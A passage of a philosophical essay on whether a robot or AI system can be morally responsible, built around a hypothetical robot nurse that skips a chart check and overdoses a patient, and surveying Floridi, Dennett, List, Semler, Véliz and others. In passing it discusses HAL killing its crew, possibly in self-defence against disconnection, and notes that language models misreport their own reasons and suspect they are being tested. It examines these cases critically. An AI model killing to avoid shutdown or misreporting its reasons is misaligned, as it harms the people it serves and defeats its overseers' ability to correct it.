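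The overdose is attributable to the robot if it expresses something about the robot. If a smudge on the camera had made the robot read a 5 as a 10, the overdose would only reflect the state of the camera. In fact, the robot skipped the check because it gave more weight to being on time than to the risk of an outdated chart. That is a priority rather than a belief, so beliefs alone aren't enough for attributability. The robot also needs fairly stable priorities that govern what it does, but they don't have to involve any feeling.

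*Answerability* requires the robot to be able to justify what it did. If the sister asks why it gave 10 milligrams, "I believed that was the dose" won't satisfy her, because she wants to know why it didn't check. The robot has to give the reason it actually acted on, consider her objection, and do better next time if the objection is good. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason, but Freedman and Toni found that models often misidentify what drove their choices. So apparent beliefs are enough for answerability only if they include mostly accurate beliefs about the robot's own reasons.

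Accountability concerns whether anyone may blame or punish the machine, and beliefs, whether apparent or real, are not enough to establish it. A nurse who knows exactly what she owes the patient isn't to blame for an overdose if somebody grabs her hand and pushes the syringe. Blame is fair only if the agent had enough control over what it did, and some philosophers add that the agent must also be able to feel. If "responsible" means accountable, a belief about duty can't support the fourth premise by itself.

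### Moral agency without a mind

The hospital can take the robot off the ward the next morning without deciding whether the robot is to blame. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose a "mind-less morality" that suits this situation. They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

Their theory relies on levels of abstraction, the idea that Sullins borrowed from them. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features somebody takes into account when describing a system. A mechanic looking at a car observes the state of its engine, while an insurer observes its market value and the price of spare parts. Something is an agent at a given level if it meets three conditions there:

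- Interactivity: it and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without anything outside prompting the change.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate the conditions with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box of coloured beads, which stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that Menace played, and after a draw or a win adds more of them, so bad moves gradually disappear. Somebody who watches one game sees a player that interacts and is autonomous but doesn't learn. Somebody who watches a whole tournament sees it learn, so at that level Menace is an agent. Somebody who can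 also see into the boxes finds that only the number of beads changes while the rule stays the same, so at this level Menace isn't adaptive and isn't an agent.

The same could happen with the robot nurse. The staff see it learn the habits of the ward, while an engineer with access to all its stored data may see only a fixed procedure for updating numbers. It would be very strange if the robot's blame for the overdose depended on whether the sister or the engineer described it. Floridi and Sanders avoid this result because, on their theory, being a moral agent doesn't make something blameworthy.

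On this theory, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both take in information about a patient, make their own decisions and revise their methods as they learn. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a machine, but an observer who looks only at the three conditions can't tell which is which, so Floridi and Sanders count both as moral agents.

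They judge how good such an agent is by a threshold. People choose a quantity to watch and a tolerance for it, and the agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the tolerance and evil if any of them doesn't. Suppose the quantity is the difference between the dose given and the dose prescribed, and the tolerance is half a milligram. The difference in the robot's case is

|10 − 5| = 5 milligrams,

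which is ten times the tolerance, so one late evening makes the robot evil. By that standard, so is almost every nurse with a long career. Floridi and Sanders suggest something more lenient for an email filter, which may misjudge a fixed percentage of messages. If the hospital tolerated one wrong dose in every 10,000, the robot could remain a good agent on the night of the overdose. But then "good" means little more than "reliable".

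Floridi and Sanders say that the robot is *accountable* for the overdose but not *responsible* for it. They use "accountable" to mean that the robot is the source of an act that can be judged morally, which is much closer to having caused the harm than to deserving blame for it. Responsibility also requires the right intentions. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, so on their view he was accountable but not responsible. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* instead treats being accountable and being morally responsible as the same thing.

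People may respond to an accountable machine with increasing severity by monitoring and modifying it, cutting it off from other systems, or deleting it without a backup. None of these measures is punishment, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river for flooding. They are sensible ways to deal with the robot, and nobody needs a theory of its mind to use them. Holding the machine accountable also helps when dozens of programmers, testers, managers and suppliers have contributed to it and none is clearly at fault, because the hospital can still identify the source of the harm and correct it.

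However, the theory does not support the fourth premise, because it allows for moral agents that aren't responsible for what they do. The phrase "moral agent" may also add little, since hospitals withdraw and repair faulty pumps without calling them moral agents. Brey (2014) prefers to study artefacts as "moral factors", which affect moral outcomes without being agents. Calling the robot accountable could even do harm if its makers took this as a reason to stop investigating. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses whether a program could ever change itself so much that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. The theory of mind-less morality does not imply that it could.

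Sullins builds on this theory but goes further, claiming that robots that meet his conditions will have responsibilities and rights. Floridi and Sanders, for example, call a search-and-rescue dog a moral agent because it saves lives, but they don't hold it responsible, because to the dog the search is a game. Sullins thinks that a good guide dog shares the praise with its trainer and may even have "some meagre moral responsibilities". Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability alone aren't enough to give a robot the responsibilities of a nurse, so his argument also needs the belief about duty.

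### A guilty mind

Daniel Dennett requires more than a belief about duty. His essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which reappeared as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), is about HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Killing somebody is murder only if the killer has a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Under the definition Dennett quotes, a guilty mind can be a purpose, a belief, or negligence, which the definition counts as a nonmental state. It doesn't require remorse or any other emotion, so Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who supposedly has none, could be guilty of murder.

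Dennett thinks purposes and beliefs of this colourless kind are nothing special in a computer. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, it found a winning attack that its designers hadn't found, and at one point it took a pawn while its own king was under threat, which none of them would have dared to do. So Deep Blue deserves the credit for the win. The designers deserve congratulations too, but in the way that Kasparov's teachers do when he wins. Deep Blue couldn't deserve blame, though, because it could only play chess and couldn't even think of cheating.

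To be morally responsible, a machine would need to know something about human life. It would also need what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL seems to have both. It says it can't rid itself of the suspicion that there is something odd about the mission, so it has noticed one of its own thoughts and would like to be free of it. Deep Blue keeps track of the lines of play it has already searched, but this is a fixed policy that its programmers built in. Deep Blue can't examine the way it plays, find fault with it and change it.

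The overdose helps explain why this condition is reasonable. The robot had a false belief about the dose, which is normally an excuse. But it is blamed for not suspecting that its belief was out of date, and only something that can have beliefs about its own beliefs can suspect that. The robot also wanted to be on time. A careful nurse in a hurry has the same desire, but she doesn't want it to affect whether she checks a chart. A pump can't neglect to question its beliefs or restrain its desires. So even if negligence isn't itself a state of mind, only something with a fairly complicated mind can be negligent.

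Dennett wants the self-monitoring to be flexible. Without that requirement, the condition would be too easy to meet. A program that timestamped its records and flagged those more than six hours old could be said to have beliefs about the age of its beliefs. The robot would come much closer to what Dennett wants if it noticed that it makes more mistakes when it skips checks, concluded that it had been giving punctuality too much weight, and changed its habits on other rounds as well. None of this obviously requires the robot to feel anything, so a defender of Sullins could add the condition and still rely on apparent beliefs. The belief about duty would then no longer be enough by itself, and fewer machines would qualify.

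Even a machine with a guilty mind may have an excuse. Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress. HAL might plead self-defence, because the astronauts were about to disconnect it and it may not have known that the disconnection could be reversed. For brainwashing, Dennett suggests asking whether the agent can still think for itself, which he takes to mean that it can respond to reasons. Someone who is largely impervious to new evidence has lost part of this ability.

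### Could the robot have checked the chart?

Selmer Bringsjord would excuse the robot for a simpler reason, which is that it could only do what its program made it do. On his view, the robot didn't choose to skip the check, just as his much simpler robot PERI doesn't choose whether to hold its globe or drop it.

Sullins answers this objection by noting that upbringing shapes people too, and also mentions the philosopher Joseph Emile Nadeau, who drew the opposite conclusion about robots. Nadeau held that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, which would take a strictly logical machine. Humans don't work like that, so on this view a suitable robot would be the first truly moral agent on Earth.

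Hardly anyone will want to accept Nadeau's view, but Sullins's reply is also incomplete. It shows that the actions of both people and PERI have causes, but leaves open whether both are in control or neither is. We need an account of control under which an ordinary person has it and PERI doesn't.

List argues that explaining something as an agent presupposes that it has alternatives. When political scientists explain why somebody voted for a party, they assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them against what she wanted, and picked one on that basis. Without several parties, she would have had nothing to compare. Similarly, if the best explanation of the robot's behaviour is that it weighed the check against the delay, we are already committed to saying that checking was an option.

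List argues that a robot with a completely deterministic program can still have more than one possible course of action, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose the robot believes that it is late and that it read the chart at noon, and it wants to finish the round. Suppose also that 1,000 different states of its memory amount to these same beliefs and aims. From 700 of these states, the program goes on to check the chart, and from the other 300 it goes straight to the patient. Only one action is possible given the exact state, but both are possible given only what the robot believes and wants. List holds that what is possible given an agent's beliefs and aims is what matters for choice, in humans as well as machines.

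PERI fails List's test for choice, because List ascribes choice only where this explains a system's behavior clearly better than a mechanical description would. A program instructing PERI to drop the globe explains everything it does. People pass the test, and a sufficiently complex robot could too, so List supplies the distinction that Sullins's reply lacked. List doesn't require an agent to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink.

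But List's alternatives may not be enough to justify blame. In the example, the robot had the same beliefs and aims whether it checked or not, so the difference came from details of its memory that had nothing to do with the patient. If nothing else separated the two outcomes, whether it checked was a matter of luck, much as it would be for a PERI with a random element. Before blaming the robot, we want to know whether a good reason would have made it check. Would it have reread the chart if the sister had mentioned at six that several doses had changed that day? If so, it had a kind of control that variation alone doesn't provide.

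The alternatives also have to be worth having. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but nobody would say he directs his own life. If the hospital had blocked access to charts during the round, and the robot could decide only whether to give the morphine at once or ten minutes later, it would have had alternatives but lacked the important one of checking the chart first.

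List accepts that free will in his sense isn't enough for moral responsibility. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. So his argument removes one obstacle to holding a robot accountable, and only if we can't explain the robot's behaviour better in some other way.

### Values that somebody else put there

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the way a robot acquired its capacities might prevent it from being responsible for anything, even if it had every capacity discussed so far and more, including higher-order beliefs, critical reflection on its values, and consciousness.

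They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now enjoys the long hours, and when she reflects on her new values she approves of them, just as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. The difference lies in their history, since nothing in their present psychology explains it.

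Engineers give a robot its values, and Hakli and Mäkelä think this resembles what happened to Beth more than it resembles growing up. The same goes for a robot that learns, because it needs some aim before it can learn anything, such as a reward to maximise. Its makers have to supply that aim, and the robot can't get rid of it afterwards. Mele calls an attitude compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be stuck with it, and Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that a robot isn't responsible for actions that spring from compelled attitudes. Bringsjord objects to outside causes as such, but Hakli and Mäkelä accept that people's characters may have them and object only to those that produce compelled attitudes.

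Their account handles the most obvious human case well. Suppose a hospital manager has a careful nurse brainwashed so that she values punctuality above everything else, and the next evening she gives the overdose. Most of us would blame the manager. Yet the nurse doesn't lose every kind of responsibility. The sister can still ask her why she skipped the check, and if the nurse can see what was wrong with skipping it and change, she is answerable. The brainwashing excuses her from blame, but that excuse would weaken if she were still skipping checks ten years later, after many warnings.

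The robot differs from this nurse in that nobody erased any earlier values to make room for its present ones. Mele also describes a case like this, in which a devil creates an agent with its values already in place and no way to shed them. Mele thinks we can reasonably regard some of these values as compelled, but the example is less persuasive than Beth's because nobody has taken anything away from this agent. Dennett takes the opposite view of a similar case. Somebody could in principle build an artificial being with false memories of a whole childhood and exactly the abilities and dispositions of a real person, and Dennett thinks it should have the same moral standing as that person.

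Ordinary upbringing complicates Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. Parents might decide before their daughter is born that she will be a nurse, and deliberately and successfully teach her to prize punctuality long before she can question it. If she gives the overdose at forty, their plan hardly excuses her. She differs from the nurse whom the manager brainwashed the day before mainly in that she has had decades to encounter reasons against her parents' view, and the ability to respond to them.

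Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of bloodshed he grows uneasy, thinks about what he has done, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change like this. But the son's change began with unease at killing, and he presumably didn't choose to be someone who feels that. He could revise one set of values because he had others that he had never chosen, so having unchosen values can't by itself rule out responsibility. Being unable to give them up doesn't rule it out either. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Church, he reportedly said that he could do no other. List takes this to mean that Luther couldn't have acted otherwise without abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Even if he couldn't have abandoned them, few people would deny that the refusal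 was his own act.

Hakli and Mäkelä remark in passing that the source of a compelled attitude needn't be an agent. Evolution could then be such a source. It gives every infant a dislike of pain and an attachment to the people who feed it, well before the infant has any control over its own mind, and few people ever lose either. If these attitudes are compelled, the argument against robot responsibility threatens human responsibility as well. If they aren't, because people can build on them and revise much of what they build, then a robot that can do the same with its original aim shouldn't count as compelled either.

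Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that designed systems generally lack autonomy, though some kinds of design might avoid this, and suggests letting artificial agents evolve instead. But if a blind process can compel attitudes as well as an engineer can, letting agents evolve does not solve the problem.

Formosa and colleagues compare present AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes the systems' values from outside. They add that the systems can't critically revise those values. The ability to revise values matters more than their origin. People from oppressive homes often deserve some leniency, but we don't usually treat them as incapable of wrongdoing unless they have also lost the ability to question what they learned. Whether a robot has that ability depends on how it works now, so the staff can look for evidence of it without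 knowing who wrote its reward function.

The history of the robot's priorities affects who is to blame for the overdose, but doesn't settle it. If the developers fixed the weight it gives to punctuality, and nothing on the ward can change this, the blame belongs to them and perhaps to the hospital that bought it. The robot has a weaker excuse if it has revised other priorities in response to criticism and the sister has already warned it twice about skipping checks, but that wouldn't clear the developers. Sullins compares programmers to parents, who are one cause of what their children do but not the only one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin complained that this view "unnecessarily complicates" the assignment of responsibility. It does complicate it, but hospitals already deal with accidents in which a nurse, a pharmacist and a manager are all at fault, and they don't excuse any of them because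 the others are also to blame.

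## Whether responsibility requires consciousness

Suppose the robot that gave the morphine overdose believed it had a duty to check the chart, could have checked it, and can change its priorities in response to criticism. Many philosophers would still say it is not responsible, because they think it feels nothing. They reject the third premise of Sullins's argument, that an autonomous machine is a moral agent if it has a role that carries duties and a belief about duty best explains its behaviour.

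Semler defends a more demanding version of that premise, in which a moral agent must act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Semler argues that something could do all this without ever having an experience. The argument is about beings that are never conscious. A nurse who forgets to raise a bed rail may be to blame even though she didn't think of it, but she is conscious, so her case doesn't settle whether a robot that feels nothing could be to blame too.

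### Acting, wanting and intending

On the standard theory, people act intentionally if their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Followers of Searle, who ties every belief to possible consciousness, will object to ascribing even beliefs without settling whether a robot could be conscious. For everyone else, the doubt is about desires and intentions, because wanting something often has a feel. Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Her underlying desire is to share what she knows. She could have either desire without it feeling like anything to her.

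Some philosophers hold that to want something is to enjoy it or look forward to it. Semler objects that satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and that a cause is distinct from its effect. The objection works for the pleasure of getting what one wanted, but the pleasure of looking forward to it comes earlier and could still be part of the desire. The widely held view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action supports Semler better. On that view, a robot nurse wants its patient to be comfortable if it tends to do what it believes will make him comfortable. Intentions are easier to ascribe to a robot. If intending something means having a plan, a robot that plans its round and changes the plan when the lift breaks has intentions, whatever it feels.

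In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma thinks that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Such knowledge includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. Himma admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness but thinks it reasonable to assume that they all require it. That assumption needs an argument, because these seem to be abilities that a machine could be tested for. Himma's clearest argument concerns praise and blame rather than these abilities.

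In the Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems don't act intentionally because they have no mental states on either interpretivist or representationalist theories. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single hidden degree of belief predicts many of a model's decisions counts against this claim, but it doesn't affect Semler's argument about consciousness.

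### The concept of wrongness

Toddlers act intentionally, but they aren't moral agents, because they don't yet have moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept is roughly being able to use it properly, and for most concepts this takes no particular experience. A person who has never touched sandpaper can know what it is. Pain is a harder case, since someone who has never felt it seems to be missing the main thing about it. Semler replies that we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people, whose pain we don't feel. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and that pain changes how people behave. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know what it ought to do.

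Raffaele Rodogno, one of the critics Semler answers, argues that nobody can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly without understanding when certain emotions are appropriate. He gives the analogy of a blind woman who has a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can reason about colours in most of the ways sighted people do, but she can't grasp why some are calming and others tiring, because that depends on how they look. Similarly, he argues, somebody who had never felt a moral emotion would miss part of what "wrong" means.

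Semler thinks this requirement for having a concept is too strict. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger, since blood and fire are red. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they assume she already had the concept of red.

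The comparison with colour helps Semler less than it seems to. The blind woman's device detects red without help from anyone who can see, but there may be no such device for wrongness. If an act is wrong because it merits indignation or guilt, as Rodogno's view suggests, a robot without emotions would have to learn which acts merit them from people who have them. It could become very good at this and still depend on those people, much as the blind woman would if her device broke and she had to ask a friend. One could test for a deficit by presenting the robot with a new kind of wrong, to which nobody had yet reacted. If the robot recognised such wrongs as well as people do, Rodogno's claim would be hard to maintain.

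### Feeling the pull of a reason

On Semler's account, an agent must notice moral reasons, count them as reasons, and control its decisions so that they would change if the reasons did. Someone dividing money between two people, for example, should decide differently on learning that one had stolen from the other. People often notice what matters through their feelings, but they can also recognize a violation of someone's rights from a written description that stirs no feeling in them. Semler requires that the agent get the information, but not that it get it in any particular way.

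Among critics, Semler most often answers Carissa Véliz, who also supervised the thesis. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can act for moral reasons. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave if it has never felt pain. For something that feels nothing, "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights. Véliz thinks a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it and, following Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally.

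Véliz also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This fairly described the systems discussed in *Moral zombies*, such as programs that find poor people who might enrol at an expensive and nearly worthless college. But language models often change what they do when somebody gives them a reason. When Anthropic's later models refrained from attacking outsiders in simulated hacking exercises, their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, although they also often suspected they were being tested. The dispute is now about whether a system that changes what it does without feeling anything can count as responding to a reason.

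Semler replies that Véliz mistakes the usual case for the only possible one. People sometimes decide moral questions in a detached mood, or against their feelings. Feelings also lead people astray, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armed robots might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor frustration. Semler thinks that if we learned someone had made a long series of flexible moral decisions without feelings influencing any of them, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

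The foot example is easier to judge with two robots. One moves whenever it hears a cry. The other moves, asks whether the woman is hurt, takes more care around her bed afterwards, and stays where it is if moving would tip her onto the floor. Only the second treats her pain as relevant to what it should do, and this difference doesn't depend on whether either robot feels anything. Véliz has to say that the second robot still isn't acting for the woman's reason. That view is possible, but the example gives it little support once we know how much else the robot does.

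Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that morality can't be reduced to rules, so nobody can program a machine to make moral judgments. They also suggested that a moral judgment plausibly needs a phenomenal quality. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later concluded that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious. Semler replies that the problem with rules applies to one way of building machines and has no obvious connection with consciousness. This reply is stronger now that developers train language models on vast numbers of examples instead of writing rules for each situation.

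Véliz has a version of the objection that also applies to trained machines. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. An exception for vaccinations would fix that case but not others like it. Training has the same problem, since a robot rewarded for high ratings from patients might skip the physiotherapy they hate but need. But feelings are stand-ins too. A nurse who can't bear to see a child cry is tempted to put off the injection, but she gives it because she understands what it is for.

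A related worry is that behaviour can't distinguish a machine that acts *from* a principle from one that merely acts in line with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) address this in *Artificial Persons* by discussing John Rawls's view that citizens of a just society must have a sense of justice and not just comply while it suits them. They argue that such citizens differ from mere compliers because they would keep to the principles even if breaking them became profitable. One can test whether a machine would do so by seeing whether it supports the same rules in the majority and in the minority, and by inspecting its internal states. Nobody can do either as thoroughly with a person, and Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives.

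Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that present systems have a sense of justice, but they see no reason why a system without feelings could never have one. Their standard is too generous in one respect, because they count software that intercepts forbidden actions among the mechanisms that might secure a machine's commitment. A principle has to guide the machine's choice, not only block the resulting action. If a ward sister stepped in every time a nurse was about to neglect a patient, the nurse's conduct would be reliable, but it wouldn't come from her sense of duty.

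### Understanding somebody else's pain

Véliz claims that to understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is. The experience needn't be the same, so a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But everyone needs to have felt some pleasure and pain, because people decide what to do by imagining the results and flinching or smiling at them.

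None of the abilities Hills lists, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong, obviously requires experience, and Semler doubts that a little experience of one's own provides the understanding Véliz says it does. Mel has been sad, but she would be rash to tell someone with depression that she therefore understands it. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. People can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet they understand why causing it is wrong.

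These examples are limited, as Semler acknowledges, because everyone in them is conscious. We know of no being that feels nothing yet understands morality, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. The octopus example supports Véliz's view as much as Semler's. We may think it wrong to hurt an octopus because we assume its pain is bad for it in roughly the way ours is bad for us, and we know from experience what our own pain is like.

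Semler therefore asks the critic to explain why knowing *that* pain is bad isn't enough. Véliz could answer that a being that had never felt anything would know only that people call pain bad and try to avoid it. Such a being does seem to be missing something, but it is less clear that it would fail to understand why hurting people is wrong. A robot could see that a patient's pain keeps him from sleeping, frightens him and makes him give up walking, and could weigh all of this properly in new cases. It still wouldn't know what the pain is like for him, but a human nurse may not know that either.

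### What psychopaths show

Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and accurately report what others consider right and wrong, but they feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make someone a moral agent. She relies on Neil Levy's argument that psychopaths are not fully responsible, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and didn't choose to be the way they are.

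Psychopaths are conscious, so a comparison with them can't directly show that consciousness matters. Véliz says that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that moral emotions, which require sentience, may also be necessary. She also cites evidence that people with more callous traits tolerate more pain, which might mean that feeling less pain oneself leads to indifference to other people's pain.

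Semler discusses a similar argument by Elisa Aaltola, who distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what somebody else feels, from affective empathy, the tendency to feel it too. Aaltola holds that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people show the opposite pattern and are clearly moral agents. She concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy, which something without consciousness can't have.

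Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who know what is wrong and do it anyway. Or they may not be moral agents, but for a reason unrelated to empathy, since many of them are also poor at planning and controlling their own behavior. No known person has excellent judgment, full self-control and cognitive empathy but no affective empathy at all, so human cases can't show which explanation is right.

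Levy himself holds that moral responsibility doesn't require phenomenal consciousness. This is consistent with what he says about psychopaths if their fault is that they give no weight to other people's pain, and if guilt and sympathy are merely how everyone else comes to give it weight. A robot nurse might lack those feelings and still interrupt its round for a patient in pain, in which case it would resemble a psychopath only superficially. A robot that described suffering eloquently but drove past someone who was suffering would resemble one closely, even if the robot turned out to be conscious.

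### Motives and the "true" sense of moral agency

Even a being with all four of Semler's capacities might not be motivated to use them well. People help one another partly because it feels good, and avoid wrongdoing partly because guilt feels bad. Semler replies that if feelings were the only moral motive, people would do everything for their own pleasure, which most philosophers deny. Kantians, for instance, think people can do the right thing simply because it is right.

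This reply doesn't answer Véliz's argument, because even if people don't always pursue their own pleasure, some feeling may still drive every moral act. A nurse, for example, can be moved by sympathy without acting for the pleasure of having helped. Semler argues more convincingly that a being without feelings could want others to be well and act on that desire. It might even care less about itself than people do, because it would get no enjoyment from looking after its own interests. Véliz would say that calling such a state a desire, or a "drive", is only a figure of speech. The disagreement therefore depends on what a desire is, and someone who defines desires by what they do has no reason to think the robot lacks a motive.

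Semler also considers the charge that this isn't moral agency in the true sense but a watered-down substitute. In reply, Semler points out that the imagined being does things intentionally, has beliefs and desires about moral matters, and acts on moral reasons. A critic who says that only *conscious* intentional actions count has to explain why, and may end up excluding much of what people do without thinking. (The critic could avoid this by requiring only that the agent be a conscious being in general.)

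Semler concedes more about responsibility. Some theories make responsibility depend on emotions, and their supporters won't be convinced by Semler's argument. They may even treat it as another reason to prefer such a theory. So Semler establishes only that if responsibility depends on recognising, weighing and understanding moral reasons, a robot without feelings could in principle be responsible.

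### Blaming something that feels no guilt

The most influential emotional theory comes from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson began with "reactive attitudes" such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, which are people's responses to one another's good will, ill will or indifference. A patient who waits an hour for a painkiller will resent a nurse who couldn't be bothered to fetch it, but not one who was reviving somebody in the next room. We suspend these attitudes towards some people, such as those who are delusional, and take an objective stance, in which we try to manage or treat them.

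Levy argues that phenomenal consciousness isn't necessary for moral responsibility, because a zombie can do everything we can do, including whatever is enough to make us morally responsible. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) uses Strawson's view to reject the premise that a zombie can do everything we can. A zombie can't feel resentment or gratitude, and another person's blame can't hurt it. Madva finds it absurd, and nearly impossible psychologically, to blame something wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it will feel nothing in response. A zombie also wouldn't have the standing to blame anyone else. Himma similarly holds that praise, censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

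Madva supports this with two imaginary people. Vera behaves exactly like everyone else, but blame gives her the pleasure that others get from praise, and praise hurts her. Madva thinks this makes her less responsible for what she does. But if she knows that people are blaming her, understands why, and changes how she acts, our sympathy for her may come more from her unpleasant life than from any doubt about her responsibility.

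Suppose that Zed, an ordinary man, has occasional spells in which he feels nothing but behaves as usual. During one of them he tells an old friend, with tears in his eyes, how deeply sorry he is for something. On learning about the spell later, the friend might well feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and Madva doubts that Zed's words would count as an apology at all.

Zed's case is persuasive about apologies, which are supposed to express a feeling, but less so about wrongdoing. Suppose Zed is a nurse who, during a spell without feeling, skips a check because he is in a hurry and gives a patient too much morphine. He had the same reasons to check as on any other night and was just as able to act on them. It would be strange to excuse him because he didn't feel the hurry. Madva can accept this, since he holds that a responsible agent needs the general capacity for feeling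 but needn't feel something on every occasion. But then the capacity didn't enable Zed to do wrong that night, so it must matter because of what happens later, when he can feel guilty about the overdose and be hurt by his patient's anger.

If that is right, a robot without feelings could be answerable for the overdose but couldn't take blame as a person can, because it could never respond in the way the resentful patient wants. Semler similarly distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible by others, and accepts that we can't hold a machine without feelings responsible in all the ways we hold people responsible.

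Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it isn't conscious, and that it would therefore deserve moral concern. Love may be the easiest case, because people love the dead and others who can't love them back, whereas resentment expects at least an acknowledgement in return. Antill's conclusion could extend to resentment if resentment responds to how much weight someone gave one's interests. A robot's choices can show that it gave too little weight to a patient's safety, and the patient's resentment would then be accurate about the robot. Expressing that resentment to the robot could still be pointless, and he might do better to complain to the hospital.

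In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho also starts from Strawson's reactive attitudes but concludes that a moral difference would remain even if robots behaved at least as well as people.

Punishing a robot is harder to defend than resenting it. Véliz argues that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it. Someone who defines valuing by the behaviour it produces could reply that a robot might value its freedom in that sense. But if the point of punishment is to make wrongdoers suffer for what they did, a robot can't be punished unless it can suffer.

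### Corporations and their conscious members

People already blame corporations, though most believe that corporations feel nothing. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a corporation can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs that none of its members holds. Such a belief could arise in a three-member hospital committee that votes separately on whether a robot is safe, affordable and needed, and buys it only if it is all three.

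| | Safe? | Affordable? | Needed? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second member | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third member | no | yes | yes | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A majority of two to one accepts each point, so the committee concludes that it should buy the robot, although every member thinks it shouldn't. If the purchase turns out to be reckless, it makes some sense to blame the committee and its way of deciding, and not just the three members, who all opposed the purchase.

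Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, whose work Semler discusses, go further and argue that a corporation can have something that works like guilt. It can come to believe that it is at fault, focus on its own failures, behave submissively towards those it has harmed, compensate them, and change whatever led to the harm. A robot nurse that gave an overdose could do much the same by reporting the error unprompted, accepting closer supervision, and rechecking the other doses it gave that week.

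One objection to comparing robots with corporations is that corporations have conscious members and robots don't. How much this matters depends on why responsibility would require consciousness. If somebody has to be conscious for the reasons to be properly considered, the committee members meet that requirement, since each understood at least some of the points at issue. If whoever is blamed has to be able to suffer, the members' consciousness doesn't obviously help. The committee itself feels no remorse, and a member who does may have done nothing wrong. So the comparison shows that people hold responsible some things that have no feelings of their own, but not that this would be sensible if nothing within those things had feelings either.

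Semler thinks functional guilt leaves something out even for a corporation. If a company's structure leads to an oil spill that was no individual's fault, the company can pay for the damage and reform its procedures, but people also want somebody to feel bad. Perhaps this is why executives sometimes volunteer to take the blame. After an overdose, a hospital manager could take the blame for a robot, although this would be a poor arrangement if she had no say in how the robot worked.

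### Work for a moral agent without feelings

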